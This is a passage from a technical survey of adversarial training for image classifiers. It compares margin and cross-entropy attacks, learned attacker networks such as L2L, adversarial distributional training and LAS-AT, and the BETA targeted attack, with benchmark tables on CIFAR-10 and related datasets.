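| Max-margin, ceiling 12 | 88.59 | 67.96 | 43.42 | 24.07 | 11.45 |
| Max-margin, ceiling 32 | 84.36 | 64.82 | 47.18 | 31.49 | 18.91 |
| TRADES | 84.92 | 70.96 | 52.92 | 33.04 | 18.23 |

The method's strength is that its ceiling hardly needs tuning. PGD training with a fixed limit of 24 learned nothing, while max-margin training with a ceiling of 32 kept its clean accuracy. The latter also did better than PGD training with a limit of 8 at every attack size from 8 to 16. PGD training with a limit of 16 was more robust at sizes 12 and 16, but its clean accuracy was over 15 points lower. TRADES did better than max-margin training at sizes up to 12 and slightly worse from 16 on. The second theorem predicts that too large a limit causes trouble early in training,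 when most images are close to a boundary. Raising the limit slowly allowed PGD training to learn, which fits this prediction.

A separate experiment, with perturbations measured by Euclidean length, tracked how far 500 training images were from the decision boundary. After PGD training, 37.8% were still within 0.05 of the boundary, compared with 20.4% after max-margin training. PGD training had pushed some images farther from the boundary than its perturbation limit required, while leaving many of the hard ones where they were.

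The robustness at 8/255 held up less well. Under AutoAttack, the network with a ceiling of 32 did worse than standard PGD training, mostly because AutoAttack targets each wrong class separately. Yu and colleagues found a similar weakness in another max-margin network, which kept 47.69% accuracy under cross-entropy, 48.66% under the margin loss and 47.05% under rescaled cross-entropy, but only 39.76% under AutoAttack. Changing the untargeted loss barely strengthened the attack, so the problem seems to be that a single search heads for a class whose boundary is not the nearest. If the same thing happens during training, the method increases the distance to one boundary while leaving a nearer one in place, and the main theorem no longer applies because δ* is not the shortest perturbation. That would explain the result, but these tests do not confirm it.

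### Three attacks and two training losses

The most direct evidence comes from a 2020 experiment by Gowal and colleagues, which combined three inner losses with two outer losses. The attacker maximized the inner loss, which was cross-entropy, the KL divergence from the clean prediction, or the margin. Training minimized the outer loss, which was either cross-entropy on the altered image, as in standard adversarial training, or the TRADES loss. Every network was a 28-layer wide network trained on CIFAR-10 against a ten-step PGD attack. Gowal and colleagues ran all six combinations twice, once on CIFAR-10 alone and once with 500,000 extra pseudo-labeled images.

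The weaker test was 40-step PGD on the margin loss. The stronger test ran APGD with five restarts on cross-entropy and five on the difference-of-logits ratio, then ran MultiTargeted with ten restarts of 200 steps.

| Outer loss | Inner loss | Clean | Clean, extra data | Weaker | Weaker, extra data | Stronger | Stronger, extra data |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | Cross-entropy | 84.85 | 90.93 | 53.87 | 61.46 | 50.80 | 58.41 |
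| Standard | KL | 88.21 | 91.86 | 50.67 | 59.49 | 48.53 | 56.89 |
| Standard | Margin | 85.12 | 90.01 | 54.72 | 61.53 | 48.79 | 55.18 |
| TRADES | Cross-entropy | 83.01 | 89.12 | 54.19 | 61.25 | 52.76 | 58.98 |
| TRADES | KL | 82.74 | 88.36 | 53.85 | 61.11 | 51.91 | 59.45 |
| TRADES | Margin | 81.60 | 86.88 | 54.47 | 61.37 | 51.28 | 57.82 |

For each outer loss, with or without extra data, the margin attack gave the best score on the weaker test. On the stronger test it was last in three of the four groups, and in the fourth it beat only the KL attack, by 0.26 points. Under standard training, its accuracy fell between the two tests by 5.93 points without extra data and 6.35 points with it, about twice as much as for cross-entropy. Gowal and colleagues interpret this as gradient masking. The TRADES loss reduced the drops to 3.19 and 3.55 points.

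The margin attack trails cross-entropy by 2.01 and 3.23 points under standard training, and by 1.48 and 1.16 under TRADES. Ten repeat runs of the standard cross-entropy network gave a spread of 0.23 points without extra data and 0.25 with it. If these are standard deviations, the difference between two single runs varies by roughly 0.35 points. All four gaps are well above that, so they are unlikely to be due to chance. For comparison, switching from standard training to TRADES gained 1.11 points without extra data, and averaging the network's weights over the course of training gained 1.41.

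The choice between cross-entropy and KL within TRADES is less clear. Cross-entropy leads by 0.85 points without extra data, and KL leads by 0.47 points with it. The first gap is probably real, but the second is little more than the expected variation, so it is too early to conclude that extra data changes which attack is best. Gowal and colleagues trained two networks for each setting and kept the one with the better validation score. They measured the variation only for the cross-entropy baseline, so it could be different for TRADES.

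This experiment also shows that TRADES improves on standard training because of its outer loss, not its KL attack, at least on this architecture. Without extra data, replacing the KL attack in TRADES with cross-entropy raised robust accuracy from 51.91% to 52.76%. Using the KL attack with the standard outer loss lowered robust accuracy from 50.80% to 48.53%. That combination also had the highest clean accuracy, 88.21%, and a small drop between the tests, which suggests that the attack is too weak rather than that it causes masking.

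Masking can also occur without a margin attack. Gowal and colleagues tried MART, which treats misclassified images separately, and one large MART network scored 71.08% under 20-step PGD but 60.63% under the stronger test. They caution that relying on a weak attack can even lead researchers to stop training at the wrong point. They used 40-step PGD on validation images to decide when to stop, so their procedure may have favoured masked versions of the margin-trained networks.

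### Where a margin attack seemed to help

The test attack by Sriramanan and colleagues maximizes

p_m − p_y + λ · (squared distance between the predictions on the altered and clean images)

The second part, called a relaxation term, guides the first steps. Its gradient gives more weight to the classes whose probabilities have already moved furthest from their clean values, so it keeps the search moving in the direction it started, rather like momentum. The attack lowers λ steadily to zero, so the last steps maximize the margin alone. With 100 steps, the attack reduced the large TRADES network's accuracy to 53.29%, compared with 55.60% for ordinary PGD.

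Their one-step training method, guided adversarial training, uses an attack that maximizes cross-entropy plus the relaxation term, so it is not evidence in favour of the margin. The model minimizes the same sum, because Sriramanan and colleagues wanted the attacker and the model to share one loss and considered cross-entropy better for training. In every second update, the attack drops the relaxation term to make the perturbations more varied.

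A variant of TRADES uses the margin attack instead of the usual ten-step attack in every other update. The robust accuracies in the table are under AutoAttack at 8/255.

| Training | 18 layers, clean | 18 layers, robust | 34 layers, clean | 34 layers, robust |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One-step FGSM (Wong and colleagues) | 82.83 | 43.12 | 82.05 | 43.14 |
| One-step guided | 80.49 | 47.30 | 85.17 | 50.27 |
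| TRADES | 81.73 | 48.75 | 84.92 | 53.18 |
| TRADES with guided margin attack | 81.32 | 49.62 | 83.58 | 53.32 |

One-step guided training improves on FGSM by 4 to 7 points. But the relaxation term is in both the inner and the outer loss. In the outer loss it also smooths the model's predictions, so the comparison does not show how much of the gain comes from the attack.

The margin variant gains 0.87 points on the smaller network and 0.14 on the larger. The 0.14-point gain is within the variation that Gowal and colleagues measured between identical runs. Even the 0.87-point gain may not come from the margin, since the variant also changes how the attack takes its steps. Sriramanan and colleagues suggest that a better attack matters most in one-step training, where the attack depends entirely on the first gradient, while multi-step training is limited mainly by the amount of data.

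*Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (Li and Yu, 2022) uses a margin attack in one-step training. The attacker maximizes the margin loss plus a linearity error, which is the difference between the loss at the altered image and the loss predicted from the gradient at the clean image. The model minimizes cross-entropy plus the same error. As in Qin and colleagues' ImageNet method, the aim is to make the loss nearly linear, so that a single step should work well enough to prevent catastrophic overfitting. Li and Yu also add "flooding", which stops the cross-entropy from falling below a set level.

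Their network reached 45.8% under AutoAttack, compared with 43.4% for 7-step PGD training and 46.4% for TRADES in the same comparison. They then removed one component at a time:

| Version | PGD | AutoAttack | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 54.08 | 45.8 | 8.3 |
| Without the proposed attack | 50.20 | 44.3 | 5.9 |
| Without the linearity term | 46.06 | 42.2 | 3.9 |
| Without flooding | 50.66 | 44.3 | 6.4 |

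The proposed attack adds 3.9 points under PGD but only 1.5 under AutoAttack. As in Gowal and colleagues' experiment, much of the apparent benefit disappears in the stronger test, although here a real gain remains. It is unclear how much of that gain comes from the margin, because the attack also includes the linearity error. Li and Yu's only direct comparison of margin and cross-entropy attacks is a set of plots of the loss surface, which looks slightly flatter with the margin.

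These small gains are hard to compare across papers. Li and Yu report 39.0% under AutoAttack for guided adversarial training, while Sriramanan and colleagues report 47.30% on a slightly different 18-layer network. That difference is several times larger than any gain attributed to a margin attack.

### Why a better test can be a worse teacher

The network changes in response to attacks used in training but stays fixed during a test attack. This difference must be part of the answer, but it does not explain why the margin loss is hurt more than cross-entropy.

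Sriramanan and colleagues' measurements suggest that ten steps are enough for a margin attack, since the margin loss beat cross-entropy on a fixed TRADES network with 10 steps as well as with 100. The attack is strong enough at the start, so any weakness has to develop as the network trains on it.

Another possible explanation is the mismatch between the inner and outer losses, which breaks the condition in Danskin's theorem. Gowal and colleagues' grid is a fairly good test of this. Within TRADES, the cross-entropy attack is mismatched, yet without extra data it gave a more robust network than the matched KL attack. A mismatch alone is therefore not enough to do harm, though it could make other problems worse.

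Ding and colleagues report unstable gradients in their own training runs but give no measurements. The instability is plausible because, near a tie between two wrong classes, a tiny change in the network's weights can turn the attack in a completely different direction. With cross-entropy, the direction changes gradually because the class weights pⱼ do.

The explanation that fits the most evidence is that the margin attack is too narrow. At each step it uses only the highest-scoring wrong class, so it can fail against a network in which a harmless class scores highest near the clean image and a dangerous one scores lower. The one-number example shows how this happens. Cross-entropy is less vulnerable because every wrong class with some probability contributes to its gradient. This would explain why margin-trained networks score high under a margin attack but low under a test that includes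 a search for each class. It might also explain why TRADES reduces the effect, since its outer loss penalizes changes in the probabilities of all classes.

Gowal and colleagues' experiment shows the masking but doesn't identify decoys as its cause. One could check this directly by recording, for each image that only the stronger test breaks, whether the class that breaks it was the highest-scoring wrong class when the margin attack began. Another check would be to train against an attack that runs a separate margin search for every wrong class, as the BETA attack of 2023 does, because a decoy cannot divert a search that ignores which wrong class scores highest.

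## 2017 to 2022: training a network to be the attacker

PGD starts from nothing on every image. In each pass through the CIFAR-10 training set it repeats its seven or ten gradient steps for all 50,000 images, and nothing it finds on one image helps with the next. A learned attacker, trained alongside the classifier, replaces this search with a network that turns an image into a perturbation:

min over θ of { max over φ of the average, over the data, of L(θ, x + g(x; φ), y) }

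Here g is the attacker and φ its weights. The maximum is now over one set of weights shared by all images, instead of a separate perturbation for each image. L is usually still cross-entropy, so most learned attackers change the search method but not the objective. Two of the designs below also change the objective.

### What a trained attacker could gain or lose

The most obvious advantage of a trained attacker is speed. It produces a perturbation in one pass, whereas ten-step PGD runs the classifier forwards and backwards ten times before each weight update. Perturbations for different images may also have features in common, which a shared network can learn once and reuse. If the attacker receives random noise along with the image, it can also produce many different perturbations of the same image.

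A trained attacker might also be less prone to label leaking. FGSM uses the same formula even after the classifier has learned to infer the label from the perturbation. When a trained attacker's perturbations reveal the label, the classifier's loss falls, and the attacker's next updates move away from those perturbations. This argument rests only on the design, though, and the attacker may adapt too slowly.

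The main risk is that the attacker will be too weak. A shared network's average loss cannot exceed the average obtained by maximizing the loss for each image separately, and it may be much lower if the network is too small or lags behind the changing classifier. The attacker can also collapse, producing nearly the same perturbation every time. In either case, the classifier learns to resist a weak attack.

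The two networks may also never settle. *Learning to Defense by Learning to Attack* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2020) illustrates this with a classifier made of one number a, an attacker made of one number b, and a loss of a·b. The stable solution is a = b = 0. But the classifier lowers the loss by changing a in proportion to −b, and the attacker raises it by changing b in proportion to a, so the pair circles the solution. With steps of a finite size s, the pair drifts outwards, because each step multiplies its squared distance from the solution by 1 + s².

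### An attack network without gradients

*Machine vs Machine* (Hamm and Mehra, 2017) found this kind of circling before training any attack network. It attacked an MNIST classifier with FGSM, retrained the classifier on a mix of clean and attacked images, and repeated the process for 80 rounds. With pixel values from −1 to 1 and a limit of 0.2 on the change to each pixel, the first retrained classifier misclassified 1.1% of the attacked images it had been trained to resist, but 81.6% of those from a new FGSM attack on it.

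Their remedy was to train the classifier to limit how much the attacker could gain from its next update. The classifier minimizes its loss plus a multiple of the squared gradient of that loss with respect to whatever the attacker controls. The gradient is penalized because a large one means the attacker could raise the loss a lot with its next update.

The attack network is small, with three layers of 300 units. It takes an image and its true label, outputs an altered image, and is trained to maximize the classifier's loss. Hamm and Mehra used this kind of network to train classifiers, then tested each finished classifier by training a new attack network against it. The table converts their error rates to percentages of images classified correctly. The limits are 0.2 for MNIST and 0.08 for CIFAR-10. Hamm and Mehra rescaled the CIFAR-10 images, so 0.08 does not correspond exactly to a limit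 on the usual 255-point scale.

| Training | MNIST, FGSM | MNIST, attack network | CIFAR-10, FGSM | CIFAR-10, attack network |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No defence | 6.7 | 0.1 | 17.7 | 31.5 |
| Repeated rounds of FGSM | 86.9 | 0.0 | 66.2 | 20.3 |
| FGSM with the penalty | 91.5 | 4.4 | 53.8 | 39.3 |
| Attack network with the penalty | 89.1 | 99.0 | 22.5 | 73.4 |

On MNIST, the classifiers trained against FGSM resisted FGSM but failed almost completely against the attack network. Classifiers trained against the attack network resisted FGSM well on MNIST, but on CIFAR-10 they were nearly as vulnerable to it as undefended classifiers.

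Hamm and Mehra conclude that gradient attacks and network attacks are different classes, and that a defence against one may not work against the other. Their evidence is weaker than it looks in the table, because their only gradient attack is FGSM, which takes a single step. Training against FGSM can defeat it without stopping iterative attacks. The attack network trains for 30,000 updates against a fixed classifier, so it has far more opportunity than FGSM to find the remaining errors, and PGD would probably have found many of them too. FGSM was the stronger attack on the undefended CIFAR-10 classifier, which had not adapted to it.

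The penalty helped most where training was hardest. On MNIST with a limit of 0.4, the classifier kept 63.6% accuracy against a fresh attack network when trained with the penalty, and 10.3% when trained without it. On CIFAR-10, the two versions did about equally well.

### Giving the attacker the gradient

Hamm and Mehra's attack network has to store in its own weights everything it knows about the classifier, and the classifier changes with every update. Jiang and colleagues tried supplying that knowledge directly. They call their method learning to learn, or L2L, because the attacker resembles a learned optimization procedure. It is a convolutional network whose last layer squashes each output to between −1 and 1 and multiplies it by ε. They compared three inputs:

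- **Image only.** The attacker receives the clean image and nothing about the classifier's current state.
- **Image and gradient.** It also receives the gradient of the cross-entropy at the clean image, the same information FGSM uses.
- **Two steps.** The same network runs twice. The second time, it receives the altered image with the gradient measured there, and adds to its first perturbation.

In every version, the attacker and the classifier share the same loss, cross-entropy on the true label. The CIFAR-10 results below are for a wide 34-layer classifier. Each is the worst of five runs, except for the PGD baseline, whose accuracies come from earlier work. Times are in seconds per pass through the training data. A pass without an attack takes 107 seconds.

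| Training attack | Time | Clean | PGD, 20 steps | PGD, 100 steps | Carlini-Wagner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 1,311 | 87.3 | 47.0 | – | – |
| Image only | 294 | 94.5 | 0.01 | – | – |
| Image and gradient | 618 | 85.8 | 51.2 | 47.7 | 53.5 |
| Two steps | 805 | 85.4 | 54.3 | 52.1 | 57.1 |

The attacker without a gradient was useless for training, which agrees with Hamm and Mehra's result on CIFAR-10. Jiang and colleagues say that it was also severely unstable. The attackers that used the gradient were strong. The two-step attacker reduced the accuracy of the classifier it had trained with to 52.7%, close to the 52.1% that PGD reached after 100 steps.

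The claim that L2L is more robust than PGD training depends on a weak baseline. *LAS-AT* (Jia, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) trained the same architecture with ordinary PGD and stopped before robustness declined. That network scored 55.1% on CIFAR-10 under 20-step PGD, slightly above the 54.3% of the network trained against L2L's two-step attacker, with almost the same clean accuracy. On CIFAR-100, the scores were 31.7% and 31.0%, although Jiang and colleagues' own PGD baseline had reached only 23.8%. These results suggest that the two-step attacker's main advantage was speed, since it came close to PGD training in about 60% of the time. They don't prove that PGD training is better, because early stopping might have helped L2L as well.

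Even that may depend on details of the training. An alternative attacker that shrinks the image internally was faster but less stable. When it was given the image and gradient, the classifier trained against it scored 53.0% under 20-step PGD but 42.7% under the Carlini-Wagner attack. This gap suggests gradient masking. Jiang and colleagues also combined the attacker with adversarial interpolation and reported 79.2% under 100-step PGD, but that score is weak evidence of robustness because PGD greatly overestimates the robustness of classifiers trained with adversarial interpolation alone.

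*Adversarial Distributional Training for Robust Deep Learning* (Dong, Deng and colleagues, 2020) could not reproduce L2L's published results with the published settings, and the L2L code was not available. With the paper's own settings, L2L scored 48.6% under 20-step PGD and 47.1% under 100-step PGD, compared with 50.0% and 49.4% for the paper's PGD-trained classifier.

### Learning a distribution of perturbations

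Dong and colleagues thought that training on one perturbation per image explores too little of the allowed region, since even PGD runs from different random starts tend to end near each other. In their method, adversarial distributional training, the attacker finds a probability distribution over perturbations, and the classifier trains on samples from it.

Maximizing the average loss over a distribution is not enough to produce variety. An average can't exceed the highest value in it, so the best distribution puts all its probability on the single worst perturbation, and the method turns back into ordinary adversarial training. Dong and colleagues therefore add an entropy term, which rewards the attacker for spreading the probability out:

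attacker's objective = average loss over the distribution + λ · entropy of the distribution

Suppose only two perturbations are possible, with losses of 3.0 and 2.9. With λ = 0, the attacker always picks the first. With a positive λ, the best probabilities are proportional to exp(loss/λ), so λ = 0.1 gives 73% to the first and 27% to the second. The classifier then trains on both. In the experiments λ was 0.01, but the entropy was summed over all 3,072 colour values of an image, so even a small λ has a noticeable effect on the objective.

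Adding the entropy term changes the attacker's objective, but the attacker and classifier still optimize the same function in opposite directions. The entropy does not depend on the classifier's weights, so the attacker maximizes the classifier's loss plus a term that is constant with respect to those weights. Dong and colleagues prove a version of Danskin's theorem for distributions whose density is bounded and changes smoothly.

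They built three attackers:

- **A search for each image.** The perturbation of each colour value is ε · tanh(μ + σr), where r is random Gaussian noise. Seven gradient steps adjust the mean μ and the spread σ, averaging over five samples at each step. This version has no attacker network.
- **A network that outputs means and spreads.** It receives the image, the gradient at the clean image and the gradient at its FGSM version, and outputs μ and σ for every colour value.
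- **A network that outputs perturbations.** It receives the same three inputs and 64 random numbers. Its distribution has no formula, so its entropy cannot be computed exactly. A further network tries to recover the random numbers from the perturbation, and its success gives a lower bound on the entropy up to a constant. If every noise input produced the same perturbation, there would be nothing to recover.

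The search for each image takes nearly five times as long as PGD training because it uses five samples. Training with either network is nearly twice as fast as PGD training. On an undefended classifier, perturbations sampled from the first version's distributions were more varied than those from PGD with random starts, with an average Euclidean distance between them of 1.95 compared with 1.56.

Dong and colleagues used a set of attacks other than AutoAttack and counted an image as correctly classified only if it withstood all of them. The set included PGD, a margin attack and 200 attempts per image to imitate the internal features of images from other classes. This demanding test left the released feature-scattering network with 37.4% accuracy, within a point of its accuracy under AutoAttack.

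| Training attack | CIFAR-10, clean | CIFAR-10, all attacks | CIFAR-100, all attacks | SVHN, all attacks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 86.9 | 48.3 | 24.5 | 73.4 |
| Distribution, search for each image | 86.9 | 50.6 | 27.1 | 75.6 |
| Distribution, network outputs means and spreads | 87.8 | 50.0 | 26.9 | 75.0 |
| Distribution, network outputs perturbations | 88.0 | 49.8 | 26.8 | 74.1 |

All three versions beat PGD training on every dataset, and the version without an attacker network was the most robust each time, so the improvement did not come from the learned attacker. Using one made the method about ten times faster and kept most of the benefit of the new objective. Dong and colleagues suspect that their networks were too small to find a suitable distribution for every image.

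Several results suggest that variety caused the gain. Under 100-step PGD, L2L with the same kind of network but no entropy term scored about 4 points lower than either network version. Robustness rose as λ increased from zero, then fell. The gain does not seem to come from a larger loss, because against robust classifiers the three attacks were about as strong as 20-step PGD. Against an undefended classifier, the networks were weaker than PGD, leaving 9% to 10% accuracy where PGD left none.

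The lead over PGD training shrank from about 2 points to less than 1 when Dong and colleagues adopted the early stopping and weight decay of a stronger PGD recipe. Under 100-step PGD, PGD training scored 54.2%, and their three versions scored 55.0%, 54.6% and 54.4%. The gains shrank less when they used the TRADES loss instead, with accuracy under all attacks rising from 52.6% to between 53.7% and 54.2%.

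### Choosing the settings of a gradient attack

LAS-AT, which stands for adversarial training with a learnable attack strategy, leaves the perturbations to PGD. Its second network only chooses how PGD runs. For each training image, the strategy network outputs probabilities for three settings:

- the perturbation limit, from 3 to 15 on the 255-point scale
- the step size, from 1 to 6
- the number of steps, from 3 to 15

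The method draws one combination, PGD uses it to maximize cross-entropy, and the classifier trains on the resulting adversarial examples. A2 (Xu et al., 2022) also works at this level and searches over the attack's individual steps.

No gradient can pass through a choice such as "seven steps", so the strategy network needs reinforcement learning. Jia and colleagues use REINFORCE, an old algorithm that tries a choice, measures a reward, and changes the probability of that choice in proportion to the reward. The reward has three parts:

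reward = loss on the attacked image − 2 · (robust loss after a trial update) − 4 · (clean loss after a trial update)

The first part is the attacker's usual objective. For the other two, the method makes a trial update of the classifier on the attacked images, then measures the updated classifier's loss under a standard attack with ten steps and a limit of 8, and its loss on the clean images. Both losses count against the chosen settings.

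These terms depart from the min-max problem. An attacker that only maximizes the classifier's loss would choose the largest perturbation limit available, because a larger region contains all the perturbations of a smaller one. The trial update instead rewards settings that improve the classifier, so part of the attacker's objective is the defender's goal, measured one update ahead.

LAS-AT's strategy network adds computation, but not much if it seldom updates. On an 18-layer classifier, PGD training took 261 minutes. LAS-AT took 1,378 minutes when both networks updated equally often and 365 minutes, 40% more than PGD training, with the less frequent strategy updates that Jia and colleagues chose. LAS-AT therefore doesn't save time, as the attackers that output perturbations do.

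The strategy network's advantage is robustness under AutoAttack, which Jia and colleagues measured on three datasets. They combined the network with PGD training, TRADES and adversarial weight perturbation, which also perturbs the classifier's weights during training.

| Base method | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-10, with LAS | CIFAR-100 | CIFAR-100, with LAS | Tiny ImageNet | Tiny ImageNet, with LAS |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
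| PGD training | 51.69 | 53.58 | 27.86 | 29.03 | 13.78 | 16.74 |
| TRADES | 53.40 | 54.15 | 25.94 | 28.12 | 12.32 | 14.08 |
| Weight perturbation | 53.90 | 55.52 | 28.86 | 30.77 | 17.34 | 18.42 |

The strategy network helped in all nine comparisons, by 0.75 to 2.96 points. Clean accuracy also rose in eight. A much larger CIFAR-10 network reached 57.61%, compared with 57.20% for the best network of that size that Gowal and colleagues had trained without extra data. That 0.41-point difference is too small to rely on without repeat runs.

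### Whether steering explains the gains

Only one learned attacker here produced gains under AutoAttack, and it steers PGD instead of replacing it. Replacing PGD might still work, since training against Dong and colleagues' networks beat PGD training under a test nearly as demanding. But their gains did not require the network, and both of their networks received two gradients as input. None of these experiments produced a robust CIFAR-10 classifier by training against a network with no access to the classifier's gradient.

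It is less clear what the strategy network contributes. Jia and colleagues removed parts of the reward while training an 18-layer classifier on CIFAR-10:

| Reward | Clean | PGD, 10 steps | AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| No strategy network (PGD training) | 82.56 | 53.15 | – |
| Loss on the attacked image only | 81.83 | 53.88 | 49.06 |
| With the robustness term | 81.54 | 53.98 | 49.34 |
| With the clean-accuracy term | 81.90 | 53.89 | 49.20 |
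| All three terms | 82.30 | 54.29 | 49.89 |

The two trial-update terms together add 0.83 points under AutoAttack, though each adds less than 0.3 alone. Under ten-step PGD, the strategy network with the plain adversarial reward accounts for 0.73 points of the 1.14-point total gain. Much of the benefit therefore seems to come from varying the attack settings, and less from the more elaborate reward.

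One of those settings is the perturbation limit. PGD training used a limit of 8, the same as the tests, while LAS-AT could go up to 15. The strategy network used the whole range early in training, but by the end it mostly chose a few large values. Some of LAS-AT's gain over PGD training may therefore come from training on larger perturbations, which a designer could do without a second network.

A large fixed limit alone does not explain the result. In Ding and colleagues' experiments, doubling the training limit to 16 sharply lowered clean accuracy without improving robustness to attacks of size 8, whereas LAS-AT mostly raised clean accuracy. A schedule that starts with mixed limits and moves to larger ones could still explain it, and earlier researchers had written such schedules by hand.

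Jia and colleagues compared LAS-AT with three of those schedules. LAS-AT scored 55.6% under 20-step PGD, while the best schedule scored 49.9%. But the figures for the schedules came from an earlier paper, whose baseline PGD network scored only 45.8%. Jia and colleagues' own early-stopped PGD network scored 55.1% without any schedule, so differences in training could explain most of LAS-AT's lead. They also report that LAS-AT beat random search and two automatic methods for choosing settings over the same ranges, which is better evidence that the learned choice matters.

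Two further experiments would separate the explanations. One would fix the limit at 8 and let the strategy network choose only the step size and the number of steps. The other would record how often LAS-AT chose each limit at each stage of training, then draw limits at random in the same proportions, regardless of the image. If training with the random limits did equally well under AutoAttack, the gain would come from the schedule, and the strategy network would be a computationally heavy way to find it.

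## 2023 to 2026: separate objectives for attacker and defender

LAS-AT rewarded its strategy network partly for improving the classifier, so the two networks no longer optimized one loss in opposite directions. That choice was practical, but in 2023 Robey and colleagues argued on theoretical grounds that the attacker and the defender should have different objectives.

### Replacing the error separately on each side

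The attacker aims to raise the classification error and the defender aims to lower it, so the game is zero-sum. Standard adversarial training replaces the error with cross-entropy for both players. Robey and colleagues instead split the game into two nested problems and choose a replacement for the error in each.

The defender is doing ordinary supervised learning on altered inputs, so cross-entropy is still a suitable loss to minimize because it is an upper bound on the error. The attacker needs to maximize a quantity that can be high only when the model is wrong.

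Their central proposition is that the margin is such a quantity. The attacker searches over every allowed perturbation δ and every wrong class j for the pair that maximizes z_j − z_y at x + δ.

- If that value is positive, the perturbation causes an error.
- If it is negative, no allowed perturbation causes one.

Ignoring ties, a model misclassifies an input exactly when some wrong class has a higher logit than the true class. An error therefore exists within the perturbation limit exactly when the largest margin there, meaning a wrong class's logit minus the true class's, is positive. So maximizing the margin over all wrong classes solves the attacker's original problem without approximation, for any classifier.

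### An error that cross-entropy misses

Robey and colleagues illustrate the difference with a linear classifier that has two input values and three classes. Its logits are −x₂, −x₁ and x₁. The input is (0, −1), the first class is the true one, and the attacker can add any perturbation (δ₁, δ₂) with a Euclidean length of at most 0.8. The logits then become

1 − δ₂, −δ₁, δ₁

Raising δ₂ lowers the true logit. Moving δ₁ in either direction raises one wrong logit and lowers the other by the same amount.

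Maximizing cross-entropy here is equivalent to maximizing δ₂ + log( exp(δ₁) + exp(−δ₁) ). Moving δ₁ away from zero increases the second term by at most 0.5·δ₁², but the length limit lowers the largest possible δ₂ from 0.8 by at least 0.625·δ₁², so the best choice is δ₁ = 0. An attacker that maximizes the margin for the third class maximizes δ₁ + δ₂ − 1, which is largest when δ₁ = δ₂.

| | Maximizing cross-entropy | Maximizing the margin |
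|---|---|---|
| Perturbation | (0, 0.80) | (0.57, 0.57) |
| Logits | 0.20, 0, 0 | 0.43, −0.57, 0.57 |
| Cross-entropy | 0.97 | 0.92 |
| Margin loss | −0.20 | +0.13 |
| Predicted class | First (correct) | Third (wrong) |

This example depends on the Euclidean limit, under which a larger change to one value leaves less room to change the other. If each value could change by 0.8 independently, as under the usual CIFAR-10 limit, maximizing cross-entropy would lead to (0.8, 0.8) or its mirror image, and both cause an error. Maximizing cross-entropy can still fail under that kind of limit, as a different linear example shows. Suppose a single input value can change by any δ between −1 and 1, and the two wrong logits minus the true one are −0.05 − 0.15δ and −2.1 + 1.9δ. Cross-entropy is highest at δ = 1, where it is 0.97 and the model is right. The model is wrong only when δ is below −1/3, and cross-entropy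 in that range is at most 0.75, at δ = −1.

### What the proof assumes

The proposition requires the global maximum for every wrong class, but gradient steps on a deep network find only a local one. A positive margin at the end of a search proves that the attacker has found an error, but a negative margin doesn't prove that none exists.

Robey and colleagues point out that their result holds for any function, whereas the earlier theorem about MultiTargeted, the test attack that searches for each wrong class separately, holds only for linear ones. This comparison makes the new result look stronger than it is, because the older theorem concerns what gradient ascent finds, while the new one concerns a maximum that the attacker may never reach. The ordinary margin loss has the same exact maximum as the best of the separate searches, so splitting the search by class helps only because gradient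 steps can get stuck.

Their claim that the usual substitution "voids all guarantees" on robustness is also too strong. The highest cross-entropy an attacker can reach is at least log 2 for every input on which an allowed perturbation can cause an error. If the attacker finds that maximum exactly, its average over inputs, divided by log 2, is still an upper bound on robust error, and a low enough value proves that the model is robust. Using the cross-entropy at the margin-maximizing perturbation gives a tighter bound. In the two-value example, that cross-entropy is 0.92, compared with a maximum of 0.97, and both are above log 2 (0.69). Both bounds require an exact search.

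### BETA and its cost

The attack that follows from the argument is called BETA, for "best targeted attack". It works as follows:

1. For each wrong class, start from a random perturbation within the limit.
2. Repeatedly move each perturbation so as to increase z_j − z_y for its own class j, and return it to the allowed region after every step. The steps come from a standard optimizer such as RMSprop, which adjusts their size using recent gradients.
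3. Keep the perturbation with the largest final margin.

BETA-AT, the training version, then updates the weights to minimize cross-entropy at that perturbation. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) presents the same formulation.

On ten classes, ten steps of BETA take 9 × 10 = 90 forward and backward passes through the classifier for each image, compared with 10 for ten-step PGD. The weight update adds one pass to each, for totals of 91 and 11, so training with BETA takes roughly eight times as much computation. The attack would take 990 passes with 100 classes and 9,990 with ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

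Eight of the nine perturbations then go unused. Robey and colleagues therefore also describe a smoothed version that trains on all nine, weighting each one's cross-entropy in proportion to exp(μ × its margin), where μ is a constant. Perturbations with equal margins get equal weight, and a large μ makes the smoothed version behave like the original method.

Used as a test attack on nine leading CIFAR-10 models, BETA with 30 steps left accuracy only 0.03 to 0.17 points above AutoAttack's result and ran about five times faster than AutoAttack on average. Targeted APGD did at least as well with the same number of steps, so the class-by-class search probably matters more than the optimizer or the exact form of the margin. All nine models have fairly well-behaved gradients, though, so these results may not hold for other models. On the adversarial interpolation network, MultiTargeted with the plain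 margin had fallen nearly 30 points short of AutoAttack's result.

### Robust overfitting

Robey and colleagues' strongest claim for BETA-AT is that it eliminates robust overfitting, which Rice and colleagues described in 2020. Training usually lowers the learning rate, which sets the size of the weight updates, at a few fixed times. In robust overfitting, robust accuracy on test images peaks just after the first of these reductions and then falls as training continues. Robust overfitting develops more slowly than catastrophic overfitting and affects networks trained with multi-step attacks.

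They trained ResNet-18 networks on CIFAR-10. Each cell below gives two test accuracies, first at the best checkpoint, chosen on held-out images, and then at the last checkpoint. PGD, TRADES and MART used ten attack steps in training.

| Training | Clean | PGD, 40 steps | BETA, 10 steps | APGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PGD | 83.71 / 83.21 | 45.91 / 39.45 | 43.64 / 40.21 | 44.36 / 42.62 |
| TRADES | 81.64 / 81.42 | 47.76 / 42.92 | 44.31 / 40.97 | 43.34 / 41.33 |
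| MART | 78.80 / 77.20 | 48.41 / 41.55 | 44.81 / 41.22 | 45.00 / 42.90 |
| BETA, 5 steps | 87.02 / 86.67 | 43.94 / 42.56 | 42.62 / 42.61 | 41.44 / 41.02 |
| BETA, 10 steps | 85.37 / 85.30 | 45.22 / 45.00 | 44.54 / 44.36 | 44.32 / 44.12 |
| BETA, 20 steps | 82.11 / 81.72 | 49.20 / 48.70 | 46.91 / 45.90 | 45.27 / 45.25 |

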